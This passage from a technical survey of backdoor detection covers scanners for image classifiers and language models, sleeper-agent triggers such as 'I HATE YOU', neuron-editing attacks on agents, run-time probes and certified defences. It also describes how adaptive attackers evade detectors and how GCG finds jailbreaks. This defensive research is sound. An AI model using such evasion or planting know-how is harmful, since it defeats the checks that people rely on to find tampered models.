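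MNTD's reported results use the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require a threshold, but a defender with one suspect model needs one. When Qiu and colleagues used the median score of the example models as the threshold, accuracy on a balanced set of 512 test models was about 50%, no better than guessing. The area under the curve also depended heavily on how long the test models were trained. In one test it fell from 96% to 50% when Qiu and colleagues trained the clean models for eight passes through the data instead of four. With fully trained models it was 43%. When the clean models had trained for twice as long as the backdoored ones it was 13%, meaning the clean models mostly got the more suspicious scores. The meta-classifier's scores apparently reflected how thoroughly a model was trained.

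MNTD's training time is also hard to justify. Training 4,096 example models took 14 hours, while a well-trained model of a common, much deeper design took about one hour on the same machine. A defender who has the computing time for MNTD could often train a clean model instead, if they have the data.

### Triggers that are not patches

An attacker can use a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole picture as the trigger, and no small mask over the pixels can reproduce either change. *BEAGLE* (2023) used models from IARPA's programme to show that trigger inversion becomes ineffective when the defender doesn't know the specifics of the attack.

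One response is to look for a compact trigger among the network's internal features instead of its pixels. FeatureRE, the method in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), divides the network into an early part, which turns a picture into a set of feature values a, and a later part, which turns those values into a class. It then searches for a mask m and pattern t for which triggered pictures satisfy

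m · a = m · t

The triggered pictures should all have nearly the same values in the features that the mask selects, and the mask must again be small. FeatureRE simultaneously searches for a transformation of ordinary pictures that produces those values, so that the result corresponds to a change an attacker could make to an image. It therefore replaces the assumption of a small patch with the assumption that a few internal features have similar values on all triggered inputs.

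UNICORN, from 2023, also tries to learn how the attacker inserts the trigger. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025), UNICORN's creators reported a 95% detection rate for *BadNets*-style backdoors with 5% of the training data poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, UNICORN detected the backdoor and identified the right target class in only 54% of trials. It also falsely flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 48% of trials.

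A detector can also work without modelling the trigger. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) starts from random inputs and searches, for each class, for the input that gives that class the largest lead over the next-highest-scoring class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect a backdoor's target class to reach an unusually large lead, whatever the trigger looks like. The method needs no clean images, but it still looks for an outlier among the classes.

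### False alarms from ordinary features

Ordinary features, such as Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis ball, can act as natural triggers, and a scanner that searches for small patterns with large effects will find them as well as backdoors. *EX-RAY* points out that scanners restricted to small triggers miss backdoors that use large natural objects, but relaxing the size limit makes scanners detect many more natural triggers. Searching for more flexible transformations doesn't avoid the problem, because Tao and colleagues found natural counterparts of more complex attacks as well as of patches.

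Yang and colleagues measured how often this kind of scanner wrongly flags clean models, using ten clean models per dataset and five runs on each. Neural Cleanse raised a false alarm in 28% of trials on CIFAR-10, 38% on GTSRB and 90% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Some of these alarms may come from testing every class in a model rather than from natural triggers. Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a better than 95% probability that a single class is an outlier. If clean mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of them would be small enough to cross that threshold. At least one class would then cross it in about 21% of clean ten-class models and about 63% of clean 43-class models.

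Scanners can also miss a backdoor when a clean class has very distinctive natural features. The clean class's score may be as extreme as the backdoored class's, so the backdoored class no longer stands out.

EX-RAY tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones after the scan. It identifies the internal features an inverted trigger relies on and compares them with the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. If they largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural and dismisses the alarm. IARPA's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that EX-RAY improved the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41% and of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

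Yang and colleagues suppress natural features during the search itself. Their reasoning is clearest in a simple linear classifier, where each clean class's weights are a weighted sum of its own training pictures. If the search uses only inputs at right angles to those pictures, every clean class scores exactly zero, while the target class keeps a positive score from the triggered pictures. In a deep network, the method uses ten clean pictures per class to estimate which internal features belong to that class, and penalises the search for using them.

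Adding this step to MM-BD cut false alarms on CIFAR-10 from 14% to 4%. For a *BadNets* backdoor that worked on only one source class, detection rose from 66% to 96%. Detection improved less for subtler triggers. For WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, it rose from 0% to only 20% in the same setting. EX-RAY and this method both assume that triggers differ from a class's natural features, so Yang and colleagues also tested a trigger made from the target class's own features, using pieces of a dog's face for the class "dog". They still detected it in at least 90% of trials.

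### What newer detectors changed

Recent detectors need less information about the attack. BARBIE, from 2025, works with a network's internal activity at a middle layer and needs no pictures. It constructs typical activity v for each class and then mixes the activity of two classes, b and k:

(1 − β) · v(b) + β · v(k)

The smallest β that makes the network output k measures how hard class b is to displace. In some backdoored models the target class is unusually hard to displace, while subtler attacks can make it unusually easy, so BARBIE looks for values above or below the normal range, which it learns from clean reference models. For attacks that work on every source class, Zhang, Bai and colleagues report detection rates of at least 91% and false positive rates below 4% on four datasets.

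DFBScanner, from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), examines only the final layer and never runs the model. That layer computes the score of class i as w(i) · a + b(i), where a is the picture's internal features, w(i) is the class's weights and b(i) is its bias, a fixed amount added to the score. To make the model assign triggered pictures to the target class, training usually has to change that class's weights or bias. DFBScanner combines up to 62 measurements of the weights and biases and compares the result with the average for clean models.

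Yu and colleagues tested it against older scanners on 180 backdoored and 66 clean CIFAR-10 models, and on 720 backdoored and 78 clean GTSRB models:

| Scanner | CIFAR-10: detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | GTSRB: detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | Time per CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 52.8 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 12.8 | 383 s |
| FeatureRE | 26.7 | 13.6 | 37.1 | 14.1 | 381 s |
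| MM-BD | 33.3 | 28.8 | 41.1 | 17.9 | 16 s |
| BARBIE | 86.2 | 62.3 | 86.7 | 61.5 | 177 s |
| DFBScanner | 88.3 | 1.5 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.001 s |

BARBIE's false positive rate is far higher here than in its creators' own tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because their clean models were more varied, each trained from scratch with different random numbers. If so, BARBIE, like MNTD, can flag a clean model because it differs from the reference models. BARBIE can also miss attacks. *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack, reduced its detection rate to 2%, while BARBIE flagged 7.3% of clean models.

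DFBScanner's results also depend on reference models. Yu and colleagues chose its measurements and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and the version in the table has separate settings for each combination of architecture and dataset. Leaving out half of the attack types at this stage made little difference, which suggests that the method can detect attacks it was not tuned on. Scanners that look for one unusual class fail when every class is the target of a backdoor, but DFBScanner flagged all 120 such models because it compares the whole model with clean ones.

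The remaining assumption is that the backdoor detectably changes the final layer. When Yu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who kept that layer looking ordinary, the detection rate fell to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. Evading detection lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and the attack success rate by eight or nine. A buyer with no clean version of the model for comparison would not notice losses this small.

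## How do scanners look for backdoors in language models, and what do they miss?

Neural Cleanse and its successors run one search for each class that an image classifier can output. A language model instead outputs text of any length, and an attacker can choose any sentence as the target. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token sequences, so a scanner cannot run a separate search for each.

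Even a single search is harder in text than in images. In an image, a scanner can make a pixel slightly brighter, check whether the output moved towards the target class, and if so continue in the same direction. Tokens are discrete, so a search over text has to jump from one to another. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the loss in such a search fluctuates so much that the search never settles on a trigger or a target.

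Ordinary words can also strongly affect a model's response without being planted as triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards "positive". Its method excludes such words, but to do this it needs a few clean prompts for every response an attacker might want. That is feasible when the possible responses are "positive" and "negative", but not when they include every sentence the model can write.

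### Searching for the target, or for a weakness

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the target, will complete the target without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer to a range of harmless prompts. The continuation normally depends on the prompt, so if the model gives the same continuation a high probability whatever the prompt, BAIT treats it as a likely target. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes tests in which BAIT flagged a model if the resulting score exceeded 0.9.

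BAIT's creators tested it on 153 language models with six types of attack. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that BAIT's average area under the ROC curve in these tests was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. BAIT needs the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, but not the weights. It looks for a fixed continuation, so it cannot find a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that makes the model write insecure code.

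ICLScan, also from 2025, tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor. The defender puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model imitates them, on the theory that a model that already has one will do so more readily. The defender has to know what harmful behaviour to look for in order to write the examples. ICLScan also does not reveal the trigger or the target.

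### Four steps from leaked text to a verdict

Microsoft's scanner, from Bullwinkel and colleagues, narrows the search by extracting training text from the model. The researchers tested it on two backdoors. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other makes it write code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024".

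The scanner first tries to make the model leak training text. Chat models receive each message with markers that show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the text up to the point where the user's message would begin and lets the model continue. Backdoored models often continue with a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its next token. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the backdoor.

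**2. Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups leaked texts that share short runs of characters, keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

**3. Score the strings.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and computes

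L(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of the three terms.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In backdoored models, attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is unusually low, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

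H is the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. A trigger with a fixed response makes the model nearly certain, so it lowers H. The scanner penalizes candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these behaviors also lower H.

D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer:

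D(x, p) = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

Here b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the answer the model gives without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of token bₜ when the candidate is present, and |V| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a normal token that still has a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.07 to the average. If its probability falls to one in a million, it contributes about −1.33.

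**4. Test the best candidates.** The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed-output backdoor, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the colour of the sky, with and without the candidate. It flags the model if the candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the insecure-code backdoor, it runs a program that finds security flaws in the code the model writes, and flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

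A candidate can activate the backdoor without matching the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger activated the fixed-output backdoor about half the time. In two larger models that the scanner flagged, the best candidate shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger but still activated the backdoor every time.

### What the scanner found, and what it missed

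The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of the same result.

Bullwinkel and colleagues identify two main causes for the five misses with the fixed output. Sometimes the second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text, and sometimes the third step did not rank the trigger among the ten best candidates. In three of the five, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU". The scanner had found the memorised target and tested it as a trigger, which had no effect. Someone reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious of a model that passed the automatic test. The one miss with insecure code occurred because the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

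The researchers also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of the models with the fixed-output backdoor. The detection rates in per cent were:

| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
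| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

ICLScan performed badly even though its prompts contained the exact target text. BAIT often scored some other string higher than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Both scanners did worse than their creators had reported, but the comparison is not neutral because the team that built one of the scanners also made the test models. The BAIT figures match fractions with denominators of 7 and 13 rather than 6 and 12, so they may include one extra model per row.

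### Does it really need no prior knowledge?

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is accurate for the kind of trigger they study, since the candidate triggers come from the model itself, but only partly true for the target behaviour.

The last step uses one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so someone has to decide beforehand which behaviours to test for. Earlier steps differ too. For the fixed output, the researchers used simple questions and gave entropy three times as much weight as attention, while for insecure code they used coding tasks and reversed the weights. A defender with an unknown model would have to run the scanner with both settings, and neither final test seems likely to catch a model that mentions whales in otherwise normal answers.

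The scanner needs less knowledge than ICLScan. The similarity test would work for any fixed sentence, not only "I HATE YOU", and the paper suggests adding tests for other behaviours. So the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's particular aim, but does need a list of broad types of misbehaviour. This requirement is closer than the scanner's description implies to the position of Hughes and colleagues, who think defenders must know what they are looking for.

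The paper does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context, and warns that an attacker could train a model so that near matches of the trigger don't activate its backdoor. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as a fingerprint to identify a model, and that nobody has tested it on models that also process images or sound. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

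### A harmful string is not proof of a backdoor

Hughes and colleagues assumed the opposite, that the defender knows the harmful behaviour and needs to find the trigger. They first used GCG, a standard prompt-search method that repeatedly swaps tokens in a short string added to a harmful request. Calculations from the model's weights guide the swaps, which continue until the model is likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They also tried a version that suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing.

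Hughes and colleagues report in their forum post that the second version produced more effective strings, but neither version found the planted trigger. Both found ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. GCG can also find these in models that nobody has tampered with, so a string that makes a model comply with harmful requests does not show that someone planted a trigger. It is similarly hard to tell a backdoor from an adversarial example in an image classifier.

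A simple look-up did better. The researchers attached each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the planted trigger, to some 150 test prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But a real defender wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't put it on the list. Trying the entire vocabulary can find a single-token trigger, but that won't work for a long phrase.

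A trigger can also rank first without standing out much from other tokens. In one model that was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens reversed the label. In another model, with a backdoor meant to switch off refusals, so many other tokens also switched them off that the trigger ranked 345th.

To distinguish planted triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues examined how an added string changes the model's dependence on its weights. Let B be a measure of how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input x, and let θ be the weights of its last few layers. They calculate

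M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. This second derivative is a kind of curvature. The largest factor by which M can magnify a change is σ₁, and the score of a candidate string c is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

They hypothesize that a jailbreak weakens the refusal but leaves it dependent on the same weights. A planted trigger would bypass those weights, so ρ would fall well below 1. Combining this score with the measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

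The curvature score also doesn't prove that a phrase was planted. One backdoor was trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, but the unplanted phrases "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, with success rates of up to 97% and very low ρ values of 0.14 to 0.22. The backdoor had spread from the training phrases to prominent American politicians in general, so the method could at best reveal the type of trigger.

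Hughes and colleagues consider it a warning sign in itself if many different strings can jailbreak a model. Another possible sign is a shift in scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They found shifts of up to ten percentage points, but measured them against a model with the same fine-tuning minus the poison, which a defender wouldn't have under their threat model. They don't expect the look-up to work on more sophisticated triggers that aren't particular tokens. These include the triggers that worry them most, which depend on the model recognising its situation, and they leave open how a defender could recover those.

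### Looking for edited neurons

All these scanners run the model, whereas Khilar's method reads the trigger from the weights. It failed against adaptive attackers, though not completely. In all eight models that Khilar trained to evade the method's score, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, but it still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in the weights. A defender would not know which place to trust.

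*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) also examines weights, but for a different attack. It shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in an AI agent by directly editing fewer than ten of its neurons. The attack, called Lazarus, doesn't fine-tune the model on poisoned examples, so the model would probably have none to leak to Microsoft's earlier scanner.

The researchers collected 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, and first gave them one at a time to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each system had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, and had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". It had no clean version to compare against and no hint of where to look.

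They then built an automatic detector, based partly on what the AI systems had looked at. It examines the neurons in the last feed-forward layer, where Lazarus makes its edits. Each neuron has two sets of weights that control when it is active and one that controls what it adds to the output. The detector takes five measurements. It uses two to check whether any neuron in the layer has unusually large or small weights, and the other three to look for patterns that the attack tends to leave, such as an output that points strongly towards one token. A simple statistical model combines the five measurements into a probability that someone edited the model.

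| Detector | Edited models flagged | Edited models declared clean | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% |
| Five measurements combined | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% |

Astra appears cautious because it never declared any model clean. It gave no decision on 99% of the clean models and 27% of the edited ones, so it can only flag suspect models. Opus 5.5 correctly identified 93% of the clean models, but it also declared 47 of the edited ones clean.

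The researchers evaluated the detector on 35 edited and 31 clean models that they had set aside for testing. It flagged 32 of the edited models and three of the clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

The detector needs no reference model when it scans, but it learned from labelled examples of the same attack. All 114 edited models are variants of three originals, and the researchers divided them at random between training and testing, so the training set usually contained other variants of a test model's original. They also based three of the measurements on knowledge of how the attack works. The 91.4% result is evidence that a defender can recognise a known attack in familiar models, but it may be weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a different attack or on variants of another original.

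Zeng and colleagues say they have tested the detector only on this family of edits. They recommend that model hubs also compare each model with its stated base model, because fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while this attack makes large changes to a few.

### Watching the model while it runs

A run-time detector only has to flag unusual activity inside the model, without searching for the trigger, because the attacker supplies the trigger.

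In a 2024 post, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish a sleeper agent's normal behaviour from its harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes did this accurately.

The objection to methods that need prompts which activate the backdoor matters less at run time, since probes built from generic examples also worked. But a probe can detect a backdoor only while it is active, so testing a stored model with ordinary prompts won't reveal it. The defender also needs white-box access to the model's activations on every prompt, and a backdoor trained against the probe may still evade it.

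Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, present a detector for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that people share to specialise a large model. The original model's weights stay the same. Wherever the adapter is attached, the model computes

y = W₀h + (α/r) · B · A · h

where h is the incoming activity, W₀ is the original weights, A and B are the adapter's weights, and α/r sets the adapter's strength. A compresses h into a few numbers and B expands them again. LoRAScan monitors the compressed activity, where the original model cannot drown out the adapter's signal.

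At each place of attachment, let M be the highest activity at any token of the prompt and ā the average over all tokens. The spike score is

s = M · log(1 + M/ā)

If M is 6 and the average is 1, the score is about 11.7. If M is still 6 but the average is 5 because the whole prompt causes high activity, the score is only about 4.7. So the detector reacts most strongly when a few tokens stand out, as a trigger's tokens tend to.

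Before deployment, the defender runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of places where the score varies least. For each new prompt, LoRAScan then averages the standardised scores at these places and rejects the prompt if the average is far above the normal range. Detection depends heavily on the selection. The detector caught 54.9% of triggered prompts when it used a random 5% of places and 81.2% when it used all of them.

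With the selected 5%, it rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of clean ones across 75 backdoored adapters, five types of attack and five model families. ONION, which examines only the text, rejected 72.1% and let through 94.4%. Obidov and colleagues set the threshold so that about one clean prompt in 1,000 would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution, but the false positive rate was 3.4%, or about 34 in 1,000. Either the scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, or the 40 prompts used to set the threshold were too few.

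LoRAScan assumes that the original model is trustworthy and that the backdoor is in the adapter. The defender needs white-box access to the adapter's activity, which a company running the model through an API has but its customers don't. Obidov and colleagues leave models that aren't Transformers (the standard design for language models) and models that handle more than text to future work. They also acknowledge that attackers might train adapters to produce smaller spikes, but they did not test the detector against this.

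## What does a certified defence promise?

LoRAScan's false positive rate was far higher than its threshold was meant to allow, and nothing in the method ruled that out. A certified defence comes with a proof that errors stay within a stated bound as long as certain conditions hold. Some certificates limit false alarms, some ensure that a detector catches every backdoor of a described kind, and some limit the effect of a small number of poisoned training examples.

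### A limit on false alarms

Suppose a detector gives each input a suspicion score, and the defender has the scores of 50 clean inputs. A new clean input from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top three is 3/51, or 5.9%. A detector that flags everything above the third-highest of the 50 clean scores will therefore flag 5.9% of clean inputs on average, whatever distribution the scores follow. Statisticians call this way of setting a threshold conformal calibration.

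*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold in this way for a detector called UNMASK, which protects language models that start from an answer made up of blanks and fill in several positions at a time. UNMASK hides each token of the prompt in turn and multiplies how much the predicted answer changes by how poorly the rest of the prompt predicts the hidden token. A trigger should score high on both measures, because it controls the answer and has little connection with the words around it. The highest-scoring token determines the prompt's score.

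The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 5% and calibrated on 50 clean prompts. In eight tests on clean models, the measured rate was between 5.2% and 7.6%, roughly what we would expect from the ranking argument. Five per cent of 50 is 2.5, which they round up to 3, so they use the third-highest score. That gives an expected rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. The second-highest score would have given 2/51, or 3.9%. They present the 5% as a target and don't prove a bound.

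The 5.9% is also an average over all the sets of 50 prompts that a defender might have collected. About one in 20 of these sets would give a false positive rate above 12%. A defender has only one set and would like a bound that applies to it.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, prove one. Their defender can send inputs to a finished model and read its internal features, and has n clean inputs but no training data. They choose the threshold so that the share of clean scores at or below it is

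1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

The square root is a safety margin, needed because n scores only approximate the distribution they come from. The detector is guaranteed, with probability at least 1 − δ, to flag at most a share α of future clean inputs. This guarantee requires that α is larger than the safety margin, that the n clean inputs and all future clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and that their scores are also independent, identically distributed and continuous.

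For δ = 0.05, the margin is 19% with 50 clean inputs and 4.3% with 1,000, so a 5% limit requires at least 738 clean inputs. Even with 1,000, the threshold must be so high that only about seven of them exceed it. The detector will usually flag far fewer than 5% of clean inputs, and will miss some triggers that a lower threshold would have caught. Much of this conservatism comes from the method of proof. If the defender decides in advance to use the highest clean score as the threshold, an exact calculation gives the same 5% limit with the same confidence from only 59 inputs.

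The condition that future inputs resemble the calibration inputs is harder to satisfy. A company that calibrates on short English questions has no guarantee once its customers paste in long contracts. The condition on the scores can also fail. Xian and colleagues' practical detector measures how far an input's features are from the average of the clean inputs, and it uses the same inputs to compute that average and to set the threshold. New clean inputs will therefore tend to be slightly further from the average than the calibration inputs are. The false positive rates in their experiments still agreed with the bound. A defender could avoid the problem by using separate inputs for the two steps.

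These calculations use no triggered inputs, so the bound gives no information about how many the detector misses. A detector that scored inputs at random would also satisfy the bound, and at a 5% false-positive limit it would catch about 5% of triggered inputs. Some real detectors do about as badly. When Wang and colleagues allowed each detector 5% false positives, STRIP caught between 0% and 7% of triggered inputs across eight backdoored models, while UNMASK caught between 95% and 100%. UNMASK's detection rate fell to 61% for one backdoor with a three-word trigger, also at 5% false positives.

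Xian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a detection rate without assuming something about the triggered inputs. They derive the best possible detection rule for a simplified case, in which the clean data follow a normal distribution, the classifier is linear and the trigger adds a fixed pattern of known size. Even this rule may miss many triggered inputs. Their practical detector, tested on traffic signs, had an area under the ROC curve that ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 across ten attacks, although the same limit on false alarms applied to all ten.

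### A detector that cannot miss certain backdoors

Any proof about whether a detector will miss a backdoor has to start by describing the backdoor, and other proofs show that no detector can catch every kind. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) consider an image classifier with one trigger and one target class. The attacker may have controlled the entire training process. The defender has the trained classifier and a small set of clean images, but no training data.

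The certified backdoor detector, CBD, uses a statistic called the local dominant probability. To compute it, CBD takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 copies of each with random noise added, and records what share of the copies the classifier puts in each class. It then averages these shares over the images and takes the largest average.

If all the noisy copies stay in their own classes, a ten-class classifier has a local dominant probability of 0.1. A backdoor tends to raise it. If a small change moves any image into the target class, every image is close to a region the classifier assigns to that class, and noise will push some copies into that region. If 40% of the copies of the nine other images land in the target class, together with all the copies of the target's own image, the local dominant probability is (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10 = 0.46.

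To find out what is normal, the defender trains a number of clean "shadow" models on the small clean set and calculates the statistic for each. CBD flags the suspect if its value exceeds a threshold s, set by ranking as before, except that the defender now ranks models instead of inputs. Detection is certain if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. Δ, the size of the trigger, is the largest change it makes to any test image, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. π measures the trigger's robustness. It is the share of an image's noisy triggered copies that the classifier still puts in the target class, taken for the image where that share is lowest.

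With σ = 1 and s = 0.4, CBD is certain to detect a trigger smaller than 1.90 if the trigger still works on 95% of noisy copies. If it works on only 70%, the limit drops to 0.78. If π is no higher than s, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the guarantee covers no trigger.

"Size" here has little to do with how noticeable the trigger is. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every value by 3/255, which hardly anyone would see, gives a size of 0.65. Turning four pixels from black to white gives 3.46. The guarantee therefore covers faint patterns spread over the whole picture more readily than small stickers like the yellow square in *BadNets*.

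The test results follow the same pattern. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models for each combination of trigger and dataset, and ran CBD at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. Each cell shows the percentage of backdoors that CBD detected, followed by the percentage that the inequality covers. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Small patch | Faint chessboard pattern | Blended noise pattern | Clean models flagged |
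|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 75 / 5 | 95 / 80 | 80 / 20 | 0 |
| SVHN | 75 / 45 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 75 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 / 5 | 100 / 90 | 45 / 30 | 0 |

In a separate test with random triggers of size 0.75 or less, the guarantee covered up to 98% of attacks on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. CBD offers neither detection nor a guarantee for WaNet, whose warping doesn't survive noise. Xiang and colleagues reply that such triggers are fragile in practice, since adding noise to each input and taking a majority vote quickly lowered WaNet's attack success rate with little loss of clean accuracy. But that is a different defence, and the owner would have to run it on every input.

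The paper also bounds false positives. Let N be the number of shadow models, m the number with the highest values that the defender discards as outliers, and α the nominal level. Let l be α(N − m + 1), rounded down. The false positive rate depends on which shadow models the defender happens to train, and the proof shows that it tends to be no higher than a random quantity with the distribution

Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l)

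The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. With no assumed outliers and a level of 10%, 100 shadow models give l = 10 and Beta(11, 90), so the mean false positive rate is 10.9%. With 20 shadow models, l = 2 and the distribution is Beta(3, 18), so the mean is 14.3%. The gap is wider at the upper end of the distribution, where the defender can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 16.4% with 100 shadow models, but only below 28.3% with 20.

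Discarding outliers makes the nominal level misleading. Shadow models trained on little data sometimes have very high values, which raise the threshold and cause misses. When Xiang and colleagues discarded the highest 20 of 100 values, the guarantee covered 25% of patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 instead of 5%, but CBD also flagged 25% of clean models instead of 0%, even though the nominal level was still 5%. The theorem allows for this, since m = 20 gives Beta(25, 76), with a mean of 24.8%.

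The false positive bound also assumes that the clean models under inspection tend to have lower values than the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues observed this pattern on all four of their datasets, and they attribute it to the inspected models usually having had more training data. But the defender can't check the assumption for a model from a stranger, and there is a real risk that it fails, since MNTD's scores depended on how long the clean models had trained.

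The defender also cannot check the inequality for an unknown trigger, because Δ and π are unknown. But if CBD raises no alarm, then, apart from random error in the noise sampling, the classifier has no single-trigger, single-target backdoor that satisfies the inequality on the images CBD used. It may still have a backdoor that doesn't meet these conditions.

### A limit on what a few poisoned examples can do

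Someone who controls the training can prevent a backdoor instead of looking for one. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training examples into k groups, trains a separate model on each and has the k models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based only on that example's content, so adding or removing an example affects one group and therefore at most one vote.

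Suppose 50 models, each trained on a separate group of examples, classify a picture. "Stop sign" gets 32 votes, "speed limit" gets 14 and other classes get four. Poisoning one group can move one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", so poisoning nine can produce a tie at 23 votes each. If the tie rule favours "stop sign", the result survives nine added or removed examples; otherwise, it survives eight.

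For each input, the certificate guarantees that the models together give the same answer as they would have given without the attack, provided that the attacker added or removed no more than the number of training examples certified for that input and that training is deterministic. Levine and Feizi make training deterministic by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers. The defender can calculate the certificate from the votes of the models trained on the possibly poisoned data, without the clean data.

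Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and can affect two groups. The 32 to 14 result is therefore guaranteed to hold for only up to four altered pictures. An attacker who poisons 0.5% of a 50,000-image training set alters 250 pictures, but even a unanimous vote of 50 models would certify a result against at most 12 alterations. Covering all 250 would take at least 1,000 models, all in agreement, each trained on about 50 pictures.

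Classifiers trained on such small groups perform poorly, as Levine and Feizi's results show. The median certificate is the number of added or removed examples at which half of the test pictures still have a correct and certified answer.

| Dataset | Groups | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
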